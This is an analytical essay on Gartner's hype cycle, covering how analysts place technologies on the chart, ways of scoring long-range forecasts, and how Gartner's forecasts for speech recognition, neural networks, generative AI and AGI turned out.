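# Gartner's hype cycle and the record of long-range forecasts of neural computing and AI

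## The hype cycle, neural computing and how a forecast is judged

The Gartner hype cycle is a chart of how expectations about a new technology change over time. The line climbs steeply, drops, and then rises more gently before leveling off. Analysts at Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, mark each technology as a dot on the line. *A model for picking technology winners?* (Davidson, 2009) traces the model to 1995, when the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn observed that promising new technologies seemed to evolve in a predictable way. The firm now publishes many of these charts, some for fields as narrow as software engineering (*Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025*; Gartner, 2025). AI and brain-inspired computing have appeared on them repeatedly, so the charts are an unusually long record of what one prominent forecaster expected of these technologies.

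### Gartner and its clients

Gideon Gartner and David Stein founded Gartner in 1979 to sell research on the computer industry to companies that bought and sold hardware. The firm took in $6.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and $5.1 billion of that came from subscriptions to its research and advice. Most of the rest came from conferences and consulting. The firm counted 13,300 client enterprises at the end of that year. A subscription typically runs for at least twelve months and gives the user access to published research and to the firm's analysts.

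Gartner's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual filing with American regulators, lists both "users and providers of technology" as customers, so some of the companies whose products appear on the hype cycle also pay the firm that draws it. Gartner says that it produces its research without input or influence from any third party. Technology vendors accounted for a little under a quarter of the value of its subscription contracts, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. The rest came from other clients, who mainly want advice on what to do this year. Neither group has much reason to pay for a review of what the charts got right a decade ago.

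Gartner also reserves the full hype cycle research for paying clients, so outsiders who want to test the charts mostly have to work from the pictures and press releases, without the reasoning behind each technology's placement.

### The five phases

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) set out the model in detail for the firm's clients. It labelled the vertical axis "visibility" and the horizontal axis "maturity". Gartner now describes the vertical axis as expectations and the horizontal axis as the proven value of an innovation over time. The change is significant because anyone can estimate visibility by counting news stories, while expectations are much harder to measure.

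The curve starts at the *technology trigger*, which Gartner now calls the innovation trigger. This is a breakthrough, public demonstration or press release that brings publicity. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist at this stage, and nobody can buy a usable product. Linden and Fenn gave the micro fuel cells of 2003 as an example. Media coverage then carries the technology up to the *peak of inflated expectations*. The first products reach the market on the way up, and they are expensive and awkward to use. Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected the chips inside them to eventually cost about $5. Near the peak, many small vendors enter the market and more companies look into the technology, though most of these companies don't act on it.

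Then early products disappoint and bad press begins. In the *trough of disillusionment*, some trials fail in public, journalists lose interest, and vendors merge or close. The surviving vendors keep improving their products, and a few early users find the technology useful. On the *slope of enlightenment*, second- and third-generation products arrive and companies learn where the technology is worth using. When this stage begins, often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted it. The *plateau of productivity* begins when adoption surges, a point Linden and Fenn put at roughly 30% of the target audience.

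That 30% is one of the few numbers in the model that an outsider could check, but it is loosely defined. In their diagram, Linden and Fenn count both organizations that have adopted the technology and those still adopting it. They also allow the target audience to change, so a technology that fails with the general public but survives in a niche could reach 30% of that smaller group. A fair test has to keep the target audience the same as it was at the time of the forecast.

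### Three speeds and the time to plateau

Technologies cross the curve at very different rates. Linden and Fenn described three:

- "Fast-track" technologies take two to four years. They work well early and spread without much fanfare, largely skipping the peak and the trough, as instant messaging and text messages did.
- "Normal" technologies, which meet few obstacles, take five to eight years.
- "Long-fuse" technologies take one or two decades. E-mail and the internet are among the examples.

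A technology may have a long fuse because, for example, it needs new basic science, infrastructure that does not exist yet, or skills that few people have. Another warning sign is a "science-fiction-style fascination" that runs far ahead of what the technology can do, and Linden and Fenn gave AI as an example. They described AI as one of the technologies that seem to be perpetually emerging, and called it a "phoenix", their word for a technology that repeatedly cycles between enthusiasm and disappointment. Some AI techniques that had excited people in the 1980s, such as expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), had by then shrunk to niche uses, though Linden and Fenn thought they might come back.

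This was a modest description of AI, and it would have been difficult to prove wrong, because most histories would fit the claim that a technology may take two decades or may loop indefinitely. The two decades also need a starting point. If they began in the 1950s, when researchers founded AI as a field, AI had already overrun them by 2003.

The charts also give a more testable estimate, the time to plateau. A symbol on each dot shows Gartner's estimate: less than two years, two to five years, five to ten years, or more than ten years. Another symbol marks technologies as "obsolete before plateau", meaning that Gartner expects them to fail or lose out to something else first. Time to plateau counts only the years remaining from the date of the chart, unlike the three speeds, which describe the whole crossing. A dot marked "five to ten years" in 2010 therefore means that Gartner expected mainstream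 adoption to begin between 2015 and 2020.

Gartner's last band, "more than ten years", has no upper limit, so a forecast in it can be too pessimistic, if the technology arrives early, but never too optimistic. Anyone who uses the charts to measure overoptimism has to treat these forecasts separately, or they will count as successes however long the technologies take to arrive.

Gartner now says that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, and that some never complete it. That is faster than the speed Linden and Fenn called "normal" in 2003. They supported their durations with examples rather than a dataset, so the difference alone does not show that technologies have sped up.

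### Two senses of neural computing

"Neural computing" can mean software or hardware. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, or "neurons". Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on. Training changes the weights over many examples until the outputs are right. An ordinary computer can do this arithmetic, but most networks train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first designed for drawing images on screens and that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. Chatbots, machine translation and image recognition all use such networks.

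A neuromorphic chip, by contrast, imitates neurons in its circuits. In many designs, a circuit sends out a brief pulse, or "spike", only when enough input has built up. Memory and processing are close together, as they are in the brain. A conventional computer uses much of its time and energy to move data between a processor and a separate memory, and designers of neuromorphic chips mainly hope to save that energy. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, and Intel's Loihi, from 2017, are among the better-known examples.

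If an analyst had predicted in 2005 that businesses everywhere would use brain-like computing by 2025, the forecast would have been right about software, and rather impressive, but wrong about chips, because businesses adopted neural networks and ran them on GPUs. The success of the software may even have made it harder for specialized hardware to compete, since every improvement in GPUs raises the standard that a new kind of chip has to beat. Linden and Fenn mention the general hazard that a competitor can eliminate a technology before it reaches the plateau.

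The opposite confusion is also possible. An analyst who watched brain-like chips struggle and concluded that neural computing had no future would have missed the most important development in the field. In both cases, the scorer has to decide which sense of the term the forecaster meant before looking at the outcome, because otherwise a vague forecast gets credit for whichever version succeeded.

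### Four kinds of forecast

Even when it is clear which technology is meant, "Gartner predicted it" can refer to different kinds of claim. A dot on the chart shows only the current level of expectations for a technology. For example, Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, at the peak of inflated expectations. This placement becomes a forecast when combined with the shape of the curve, which implies a slump and then a recovery, and the time to plateau. The forecast would be correct if about 30% of the target audience adopted the technology within the stated range of years, though a stricter test would also require the slump.

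Agentic AI is hard to fit to the hype cycle. Linden and Fenn wrote that the peak comes when there is almost no adoption, yet in a 2026 Gartner survey 17% of organizations had deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. If they follow through, agentic AI will pass 30% adoption with little time for a trough. However, "deployed" may cover anything from one small trial to a rebuilt department, and plans often slip.

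A forecast with a date is easier to judge, at least in principle. Gartner (2026) expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. The forecast is right if the share turns out to be 45% and wrong if it is 35%. But someone has to count the projects and decide whether a trial that a company quietly merges into another counts as cancelled.

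A market-size forecast will not come out exactly right, so the scorer should choose a tolerance beforehand. CFOtech Asia's *Hype Cycle stories* includes Gartner's forecast that the world will spend $2.52 trillion on AI in 2026. With a tolerance of 10% either way, any result from about $2.27 trillion to $2.77 trillion would count as correct. The definition of AI spending matters at least as much as the tolerance. Gartner's total includes infrastructure and servers built for AI, and a forecaster who later widens or narrows the category can change the result by more than the tolerance. It also helps if someone other than the forecaster supplies the final figure.

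The last kind of forecast gives a probability or a median date. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance is not simply wrong if it fails to happen. One way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, which is a useful baseline. One can also check whether a large set of forecasts is calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

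A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. For a good forecaster, about half of a large set of events should happen before their median dates and half after. A single event that happens a few years late is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster is bad. This applies to forecasts of human-level AI, because many people have given dates for the same event.

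### Overoptimism, inaccuracy and omission

People often use "the forecasts were bad" and "the forecasts were too optimistic" as if they meant the same thing. Overoptimism is a lean in one direction, towards expecting technologies sooner, or on a larger scale, than they come. Inaccuracy is the size of the errors, whichever way they point. Take an invented forecaster who gave dates for five technologies:

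| Technology | Predicted | Actual | Error in years (actual minus predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2005 | 2009 | +4 |
| B | 2008 | 2006 | −2 |
| C | 2010 | 2018 | +8 |
| D | 2012 | 2013 | +1 |
| E | 2015 | 2014 | −1 |

The mean signed error, which keeps the plus and minus signs, is (4 − 2 + 8 + 1 − 1) / 5 = +2 years. On average the technologies came two years later than predicted, so this forecaster tended to be overoptimistic. The mean absolute error, which drops the signs, is (4 + 2 + 8 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 3.2 years. Another forecaster with errors of +3, −3, +5, −5 and 0 would have the same mean absolute error but a mean signed error of zero, and so would be just as inaccurate without being overoptimistic on average.

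With so few cases, one technology can produce most of the bias. Without technology C, the mean signed error falls from two years to six months.

Technologies that have not arrived are harder to score because they have no arrival date. Suppose the forecaster also predicted a sixth technology for 2010 and it still has not arrived in 2026, making it at least 16 years late. Leaving it out keeps the mean signed error at +2, while counting it as 16 years late raises the mean to about +4.3, which is a minimum. Scoring forecasts whose dates still lie ahead can introduce the opposite bias. The only predictions for 2035 with a known error today are those that came true early, so a scorer who counts only these will find that every forecast was too pessimistic.

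Neither average accounts for technologies that the forecaster never listed. Finding those omissions requires starting with the technologies that turned out to matter and checking whether the forecaster had named them beforehand. A forecaster could be overoptimistic about everything on the list and still underestimate the future as a whole, because the biggest change was not on it. Gartner's way of choosing topics could produce such omissions. The firm wrote in its 2025 report to shareholders that a neural network analyzes what clients search for and ask about, and that analysts then write according to those priorities. That is a sensible way to serve clients, but they will not search for something they have never heard of.

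### The dispute over the chart

Gartner offers the hype cycle as a guide to timing. It suggests that clients who can live with risk may move early, that more cautious ones should insist on a cost-benefit analysis, and that others should wait until somebody else has shown results. Linden and Fenn summarized the advice as two warnings, against buying a technology because it is fashionable and against ignoring it because it has fallen out of fashion. They argued that most technologies follow the curve because people get carried away and then disappointed regardless of the product. They called the chart a useful educational tool, but recommended other methods, such as scorecards, to companies that need to rank technologies against each other.

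Critics reply that the chart is unscientific. "Disillusionment" and "enlightenment" have no units of measurement, and an outsider cannot work out from published data where a technology belongs on the curve. The writer David Gerard calls the hype cycle a compelling story, which does not make it empirically reliable. He suspects survivor bias, because people are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and forget the ones that failed. Linden and Fenn also allow for technologies that skip the peak, go through the cycle repeatedly, stall for years as "ghosts", or die out before the plateau. Each exception is reasonable, but together they leave few histories that would count against the model. Gartner advertises the chart as "an objective map", but the legal notice on the same page describes the firm's publications as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact.

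The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Being wary at the peak and looking again after the crash could be decent advice for a buyer even if many technologies never follow the curve. Researchers have since tested whether they do. But a claim that a technology will reach the mainstream in five to ten years has to be judged by whether it does so in that time. How much weight the claim deserves also depends on how the technology's position on the curve was chosen, which Linden and Fenn say is by consensus among analysts.

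## How Gartner's analysts place technologies on the chart

Gartner keeps most of the reasoning behind its charts for clients, so outsiders have to ask the analysts how they reach a consensus. Pollock and Williams, who study technology markets at the University of Edinburgh, did so over fifteen years. They planned a short paper on the hype cycle but ended up writing a book, *After Hype* (2026), which includes a detailed account of how Gartner makes the chart.

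### The interviews

Pollock reports in the book's appendix, *Research Design and Methods*, that the researchers conducted more than 140 interviews between 2009 and 2024. More than 26 were with current or former Gartner analysts, some of whom they interviewed again in later years. They also talked to analysts at other firms, to Gartner's founder Gideon Gartner, and to Jackie Fenn, who drew the first hype cycle. Many of the other interviews were with specialists in "analyst relations", who deal with firms like Gartner on behalf of technology vendors.

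Analysts at first mostly declined to let the researchers watch them at work. Pollock instead gained access through the Institute of Industry Analyst Relations, a professional body that represents about sixty large technology vendors. He went to its Christmas event, kept attending its meetings, and eventually won a seat on its board. Between 2009 and 2019 the researchers spent about 800 hours observing its events. In 2019 they spent four more weeks at an analyst relations agency, where they watched ten briefings, in which vendors present their products and plans to analysts. They also obtained eight internal documents on how Gartner makes the hype cycle.

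The researchers had unusually good access, though much of it came through people whose living depends on the belief that analysts matter. They watched vendors talk to analysts, but their account of how analysts argue with each other over the chart comes from interviews. Apart from Fenn, the chapter on the hype cycle quotes only a handful of analysts, all anonymous, and one of them supplies much of the best detail. The quotations are also undated. One analyst describes renting software online as a novelty and another describes the excitement over blockchain, so the interviews cover a long period in which the procedure may have changed.

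### How Fenn drew the curve

Fenn drew the chart in 1995, her first year at Gartner. She had noticed that interest in a new technology tended to rise, fall and then return a year or two later. She sketched the ups and downs, named the stages and added some technologies as examples. Gartner published the result as a one-off research note, but clients kept asking her at conferences when she would update it. Other analysts then began making charts for their own fields.

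The line combines two curves. A bell-shaped curve represents enthusiasm, which rises and collapses. An S-shaped curve represents the technology's performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Drawing them as one line requires a vertical axis that suits both. Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the hype cycle with Fenn, explains in the Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that Gartner thought "long and hard" about this. It decided that visibility was only a symptom and that the axis should show people's belief in the technology's future value. That label makes sense for the first half of the line, but the rise in the second half is supposed to come from better products and more users, which differ from belief and have different units.

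Accounts differ on where the names of the phases came from. Fenn told Pollock and Williams that she was thinking of *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's seventeenth-century allegory in which the hero sinks into a bog called the Slough of Despond on his way to heaven. Raskino told the Irish Times that Fenn had been reading *The Lord of the Rings*. Fenn's account of her own reading is more reliable, and Bunyan's story fits the chart rather well. Either way, the names came from a story about a journey that ends happily, as the chart does. Fenn also drew on economists' theories of long waves of growth and decline, although her curve settles on a plateau instead of continuing to rise and fall.

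The chart became famous after another Gartner analyst applied it to online business in 1999 and predicted the dotcom crash. Fenn called this a "really nice validation". It was a good call, but a model that predicts a fall for almost every fashionable technology will get some crashes right, so one success is weak evidence of how often it is right.

### From a warning to advice on timing

Fenn described the original chart as an "adopter beware" message. Vendors exaggerate, and companies that believe them buy products that do not work yet. In a later chapter of the book, *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, Pollock and Williams argue that Gartner then began to treat hype as something a client could use by buying at the right moment. The trough, for example, became a place to look for technologies that competitors had given up on too soon.

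The right moment depends on how much risk the client will accept. Gartner sorts companies into aggressive (Type A), moderate (Type B) and conservative (Type C). The firm already used these labels when Fenn arrived, and she adopted them because clients could immediately say which type they were. However, the advice a Type B company gets can depend on the analyst. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that Type B companies should invest on the way up, just before the peak. Another gave the example of telling Type B and Type C clients to avoid online software even after it had passed the peak. In Linden and Fenn's 2003 guide to the model, Type B companies begin trials only on the slope of enlightenment.

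The message may also have changed less than Pollock and Williams suggest. The 2003 guide already warned clients against ignoring unfashionable technologies, so any shift had begun within eight years of the first chart. The warning against high expectations also never went away. One analyst told the researchers that the chart's main lesson for buyers is not to get their hopes up.

### How a dot gets its place

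Gartner publishes more than 130 hype cycles a year, each covering roughly 25 to 40 technologies, according to Crable (2025) in *What Is the Gartner Hype Cycle & Why It's Valuable for AR Professionals*. Fenn put the number of technologies in the firm's database at 1,000 to 1,500, so many of them must appear on more than one chart.

Each dot on the chart has an owner, usually the analyst who covers that technology. Three or four analysts are listed as a chart's authors, but they own only some of its dots. One analyst recalled owning four or five of the 25 dots on a chart. The authors have to get the rest from colleagues and find out whether each dot has moved since the previous year, which one of them compared to "herding cats".

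The owner begins by collecting evidence. Some of it is numerical, such as forecasts of a technology's adoption and revenue. Much of it comes from conversations with vendors, who describe their products in briefings, and clients, who tell analysts what they are buying and what has gone wrong. Gartner (2026) counts more than 510,000 client interactions and 23,000 vendor briefings a year across the firm. Analysts also follow the press, and one mentioned looking at Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. Raskino told the Irish Times that stock market activity helps as well.

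Linden and Fenn say that a technology's position depends more on hype than on maturity in the early phases of the curve, and that maturity matters more in the later phases. A move from the peak to the trough may therefore only mean that journalists have lost interest, while a move from the slope to the plateau should mean that more companies are using the technology.

The owner also has to decide which use of the technology the dot stands for. Linden and Fenn gave the example of speech recognition, which in 2003 was on the slope of enlightenment for call centers but in the trough for desktop computers. Both placements could be correct, but anyone who later looks up Gartner's view of speech recognition will get a different answer depending on the chart.

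Next, the owner has to defend the dot to colleagues in phone or video meetings, where analysts say they "haggle" and sometimes fight over it. One analyst said that a typical chart involves 50 or 60 analysts, and that as many as 400 people might contribute to some charts. Colleagues ask for evidence, but one analyst admitted that it is difficult to find, and another described his own reasons as "anecdotal". The dot goes on the chart once everyone feels able to defend its position to a client, a final decision that one analyst called a "judgment call".

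All this arguing probably catches some careless placements, but it cannot make the analysts independent of each other, because they work for the same firm, hear from many of the same vendors and read the same news. If everyone in the meeting is too excited about a technology, 60 people will agree on the wrong place for it almost as easily as six. One could test the procedure by giving the same evidence to two separate groups and comparing where they put the dot, but the analysts do not describe doing this, or regularly comparing old estimates with what happened. They also talk almost entirely about where the dot goes and hardly at all about the time to plateau, the estimate that outsiders can most easily check.

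### What analysts say about their own biases

Gartner hires many of its analysts from the fields they cover. They know the technology well, but they have often spent years of their careers on it, which makes it hard for them to be neutral. In the clearest admission of overoptimism in the interviews, one analyst said that it is human nature to think the things you study are more advanced than they are, and that analysts therefore tend to "move those dots quicker than they should".

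The yearly schedule also puts pressure on analysts. An experienced analyst said that younger colleagues feel they have to move their dots every year, even without real evidence that more companies are using the technology or more vendors are selling it. An unchanged chart may make the year's work seem wasted. The same analyst claimed to resist the urge. That may be true, but people generally notice bias more easily in their colleagues than in themselves.

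Analysts told Pollock and Williams that vendors define markets to suit their own strengths, and one said that vendors are always trying to make everything look wonderful. The analysts take pride in seeing through this, and one described the purpose of the work as getting rid of unjustified enthusiasm. But an analyst who expects every vendor to exaggerate may well discount a true claim.

Analysts are also reluctant to downgrade or remove technologies on which they have built their reputations. Some technologies stayed on the chart for so long that analysts called them "perennial favourites", and they took up space that newer ones could have used. Gartner's forecast is overoptimistic if it keeps expecting such a technology to succeed, and there is also an error of omission if the technology displaces a more important one.

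### The smartphone and other mistakes

The mistake analysts mention most readily is the smartphone. One recalled that Gartner had underestimated it and left it off the chart, and that many people had made fun of the idea because they only wanted to make calls and send texts. The firm now uses the case to train new analysts to "remember the smartphone" before they dismiss something.

The story is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the analyst who told it could not remember whether Gartner had pointed out how important smartphones would be. He also dated Nokia's N95 to around 2000, but Nokia released it in 2007, the same year as the first iPhone. Gartner's old charts are a better guide to what it left out than an analyst's memory. One critic went further than the analysts and wrote that the hype cycle had never tracked any truly transformative technology. That is an exaggeration,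 since Raskino discussed the position of cloud computing with the Irish Times while it was still near the peak.

The analysts' explanation for omissions is still plausible. They pick technologies that seem relevant to their clients, who are mostly organizations, rather than trying to list every new one, so they could easily overlook a product that consumers take up first. By the early 2000s, people inside Gartner increasingly felt that the firm had missed several important developments. Pollock and Williams trace its "Cool Vendor" label for promising start-ups partly to this worry.

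The opposite mistake is to move a technology forward too soon. One analyst remembered clients who had bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to advance at a certain speed. It "languished", and they could not use it. He said this happened earlier in his career and that he had since become more careful about whether a movement was "real or imagined".

Analysts who have moved a dot too far are not supposed to move it back. "We never go backwards," one said, because that would mean admitting a mistake. They leave the dot in place and wait for the market to catch up. There are exceptions, including two AI technologies that went backwards between 2023 and 2024, but Gartner presented such changes as refinements. The rule is a serious problem for anyone who studies the charts. If a dot stays in the same place for three years, the technology may have stalled, or it may have made three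 years of progress towards a position it was given too early.

Analysts also limited how long a technology can stay on a chart, because some kept reappearing year after year. One analyst gave the maximum as three years. The limit makes room for new entries, but it also removes many forecasts before anyone can judge them. A technology with a time to plateau of five to ten years would leave the chart at least two years before Gartner expected it to become mainstream. It might move to a more specialized chart or disappear altogether. When Gartner dropped "big data", people in the industry did not know whether this was a judgement on the technology.

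### Who pays, and what they want

Gartner depends on subscriptions, and its chief executive, Eugene Hall, told investors in February 2026 that clients who use its research often are more likely to renew, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). He also said that AI was the topic most in demand, and that analysts had held more than 200,000 in-depth conversations with clients about it in 2025. Meeting this demand does not obviously give Gartner a reason to be optimistic about AI, because clients who expect it to disappoint may want advice as much as those who expect it to change everything.

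Vendors have a more direct interest in the result, because they want their technology on the chart in a position that encourages people to buy it. They also pay Gartner, and their share of its subscription contracts may have grown a little since 2024. Vendor contracts increased by a mid-single-digit percentage in 2025 while the total rose by only 1%, according to the transcript from S&P Global Market Intelligence. Some agencies coach vendors on dealing with analysts. Crable, writing on one such agency's blog, recommends that analyst relations staff use the hype cycle to align their strategy with analysts' views.

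None of the analysts quoted on the hype cycle mentions a vendor paying for a better position, though analysts would be unlikely to volunteer this. There are good reasons to doubt that it happens much. Most of Gartner's money comes from clients who aren't vendors, and many of them would be furious to learn that they had bought a bad product because its maker had paid Gartner. The analyst responsible for a technology's position also has to defend it to dozens of colleagues. Vendors can influence the chart more simply by talking to analysts a lot. An analyst who has sat through twenty polished briefings on a technology, and heard from few of its dissatisfied users, may place it too far along without anyone being dishonest.

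### Whether the chart changes the market

Pollock and Williams argue that hype cycles help shape the markets they describe. The analysts they interviewed agreed, and one said the idea was no longer controversial among them. Another said vendors sometimes change their plans to fit the chart. A third had worked with big American banks that used hype cycles to decide part of their innovation spending.

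If this is right, it makes the forecasts harder to score. If Gartner places a technology near the plateau and says it will be mainstream within two years, cautious companies might buy it because Gartner thinks it is safe, and the forecast would come true partly because Gartner made it. A forecast can also defeat itself. A warning that a technology is at its peak could persuade companies to spend less on it, so that expectations never rise high enough to crash.

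However, the evidence for a large effect is thin. Analysts and analyst relations staff benefit if people believe the chart is powerful, and their stories do not show what buyers would have done without it. The researchers acknowledge that they had only limited contact with the companies that use the chart. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* says that research has yet to show how far such tools have changed decisions, and it does not claim that the decisions have improved.

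The effect is also likely to vary by technology. Gartner might make a difference to a niche product for corporate IT departments, because its clients are a large share of the possible buyers. It has much less influence over something that hundreds of millions of people buy for themselves, such as the smartphone, which sold widely even though Gartner may have left it off its charts.

### Fenn's reply

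Fenn rejects the suggestion that Gartner invented the pattern. She calls the chart "a mirror held up to reality" and points out that booms and busts, such as those in tulips and railroads, are much older than Gartner. If the pattern comes from people rather than products, as Linden and Fenn argued, it should be older than the chart.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Gartner creates hype. The general pattern could exist without Gartner, even if the placement of a particular dot sometimes affects sales. But tulips and railroads are famous because they were bubbles, and a list of bubbles cannot show how often new technologies go through one. Raskino told the Irish Times that only about 40% of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau, while the rest get stuck along the way. He also said that a full cycle can take 10 to 30 years.

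Gartner's charts cannot show whether technologies really follow the hype cycle, because Gartner draws the curve first and its analysts then choose a point on it for each technology. Between the peak and the plateau, analysts must place even a technology that grew steadily and never disappointed anyone in the trough or on the slope. Testing whether the pattern is real requires a measure of expectations that is independent of Gartner.

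### Bias and accuracy

Interviews are good evidence of the pressures on analysts, because several analysts independently described the temptation to move a technology along too fast and had little to gain by admitting it. But the interviews cannot show how large the resulting error is, or whether the rest of the procedure removes it. Suppose that owners tend to place their technologies a year too far ahead, and that skeptical colleagues move them back by a year. The analysts could truthfully describe a bias even though the published chart was right on average. If the colleagues moved them back by only a month, the chart would be eleven months too optimistic, but the interviews might sound the same. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the charts Gartner published with what the technologies went on to do.

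## What the charts said about AI and neural technologies, 1995 to 2026

In November 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, looked for a review of how the old hype cycles had turned out. He found nothing useful, so he wrote one. His review covers about twenty years of the emerging technologies chart, the best known of Gartner's hype cycles.

### Mullany's review

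Icon Ventures wrote that the charts' predictions had held up "Not that well." More than 200 technologies appeared on the charts Mullany looked at, and more than 50 of them appeared only once. About a fifth disappeared without becoming mainstream. Only a handful, such as cloud computing, roughly followed the model's curve.

Mullany judged the outcomes from experience. The opening of his *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) looks back at the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software, had become so common that people no longer noticed it. "Emergent computing" had disappeared from public awareness. Speech recognition had seemed almost finished, then took decades longer. These are an investor's judgments and aren't based on adoption figures or Gartner's threshold of about 30%. That hardly matters for object-oriented programming,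 which clearly caught on. It matters more for technologies that found a modest niche, and another reader could easily arrive at a failure rate somewhat above or below a fifth.

Technologies that appeared only once are harder to interpret than the failures. They make up about a quarter of the list, but Gartner drops technologies for many reasons, including a limit on how long they may stay. It also renames them, merges them and moves them to narrower charts. A technology that appeared once at the peak may have crashed and recovered as the model predicts after Gartner stopped charting it. Mullany's "handful" therefore partly reflects which technologies Gartner kept tracking, and doesn't show how many followed the curve overall.

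Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle, and that people think it does because of two biases: they unconsciously remember old predictions as better than they were, and they remember the technologies that succeeded. In a critique of the model, Gerard notes that Mullany compared the chart to a hero's journey. The comparison is apt because Fenn took the names of the phases from a story about such a journey.

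The review is good evidence that the charts were inaccurate, but weaker evidence of whether they were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The technologies that disappeared count as overoptimism only if Gartner expected them to survive, and some of the supposed failures may not be forecasting errors. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* quotes Mullany's lesson that some technologies "keep receding into the future". One example is quantum computing, which was more than a decade away in 2000 and probably still was in 2016, so "more than ten years" was the right forecast in 2000. The other example is brain-computer interfaces, which would let people control a computer by thought. Mullany estimated that they were still at least a decade from general availability. A forecaster who said "more than ten years" every year from 2000 to 2016 would have been right for at least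 the first six years and possibly for all of them.

### The neural entries

The emerging technologies chart is the easiest place to trace AI and neural technologies, because Gartner has published a version of it almost every year since 1995. But Gartner published 68 hype cycles in 2005, and its charts now cover over 1,900 innovations, according to its *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. A technology may therefore have appeared on a specialist chart first. The table lists the first entry under each name on the emerging technologies chart, but the generative AI and agent rows also draw on Gartner's AI and government charts.

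| Technology | First entry | Placement and time to plateau | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent computation | 1995 | Near the start of the curve | The term died out, but neural networks, one of the things it described, spread widely |
| Speech recognition | 1995 | Near the end of the curve | Entered the plateau in 2014, in Gartner's judgement |
| Machine learning | 2015 | Peak; 2 to 5 years | Probably mainstream in about the time Gartner gave |
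| Neuromorphic hardware | 2016 | Trigger; more than 5 years | Still mostly a research technology |
| Deep learning | 2017 | Peak; 2 to 5 years | Probably mainstream in about the time Gartner gave |
| Artificial general intelligence | 2017 | Trigger; more than 10 years | The estimate cannot be too optimistic, and could prove too pessimistic only before 2027 ends |
| Generative AI | 2020 | Peak in 2023; 2 to 5 years | Trough in 2025; some applications on the slope in 2026 |
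| AI agents | 2025 | Peak; 2 to 5 years for governments | 17% of organizations had deployed them |

Several technologies in the table overlap. Machine learning refers to programs that improve by finding patterns in data, and deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers of artificial neurons. A success for deep learning is therefore also a success for machine learning.

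The first row, emergent computation, is the hardest to score. Researchers in the 1990s used the term for programs in which many simple parts interact to produce behavior that nobody wrote in directly. Examples included neural networks and programs that imitate evolution. Mullany is right that the name disappeared. But if Gartner's analysts had neural networks in mind, the first hype cycle contained an early mention of the most important computing technology of the next thirty years, and a scorer who follows the name would count it as a failure. Full credit would be too generous, because the term also covered much that never caught on, and a client could not have told from it which part to watch.

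Gartner kept machine learning on the general chart until 2017 and deep learning until 2018, and dropped both while they were still around the peak. Later editions therefore do not show whether they went through the slump that the chart implied. The time estimates look reasonable, since neural networks were doing routine work in translation, search and phone cameras by the early 2020s. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a talk about its AI chart, an analyst places computer vision, one of deep learning's main applications, on the plateau and calls it "very mature".

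Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In 2017, Gartner estimated that AGI was more than ten years from maturity. Eastgate Software, a software services company, reports that Gartner's 2025 generative AI chart gave the same estimate. Over those eight years, the earliest date consistent with the estimate also moved by eight years, from 2027 to 2035. Gartner may have been stubborn, or it may have been right that AGI was distant, but an estimate with no upper limit makes it impossible to tell which.

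### Speech recognition in 1995

Speech recognition is the clearest neural example of a technology that Gartner placed too far along. The 1995 chart had it near the end of the curve. Linden and Fenn later wrote that technologies normally take five to eight years to travel the whole curve, so speech recognition should have needed only two or three more. Even if we allow five, the placement implies mainstream adoption by 2000.

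In 2003 Gartner still placed speech recognition short of the plateau, even in call centers. According to Out-Law News' *Hyped technologies for 2005* (2005), Fenn said on the first chart's tenth anniversary that speech recognition, handwriting recognition and videoconferencing were still on the chart "as they struggle toward mainstream adoption". Gartner showed speech recognition entering the plateau in 2014, 14 years after the 2000 date. If the forecast is allowed ten years instead of five, the error is still nine years, which is longer than a normal hype cycle.

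The target audience for speech recognition also changed. In the 1990s it appealed mainly because office workers would dictate to their computers instead of typing. It became popular when people began talking to their phones, after Apple released Siri in 2011. A fair test should keep the original audience, and by that test speech recognition was arguably later still, because most office workers continued to type.

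A speech recognition program that gets nine words in ten right still leaves ten mistakes in a hundred-word letter, and somebody has to find and correct them. But it makes for an impressive demonstration, and an analyst in 1995 might understandably have thought the technology was nearly finished. The remaining errors took much longer to remove than the first ones, and much of the improvement came from neural networks. Google, for example, switched the voice search on its Android phones to a neural network in 2012. The analysts had placed speech recognition near the end of the curve when the method that would make it good enough was still immature.

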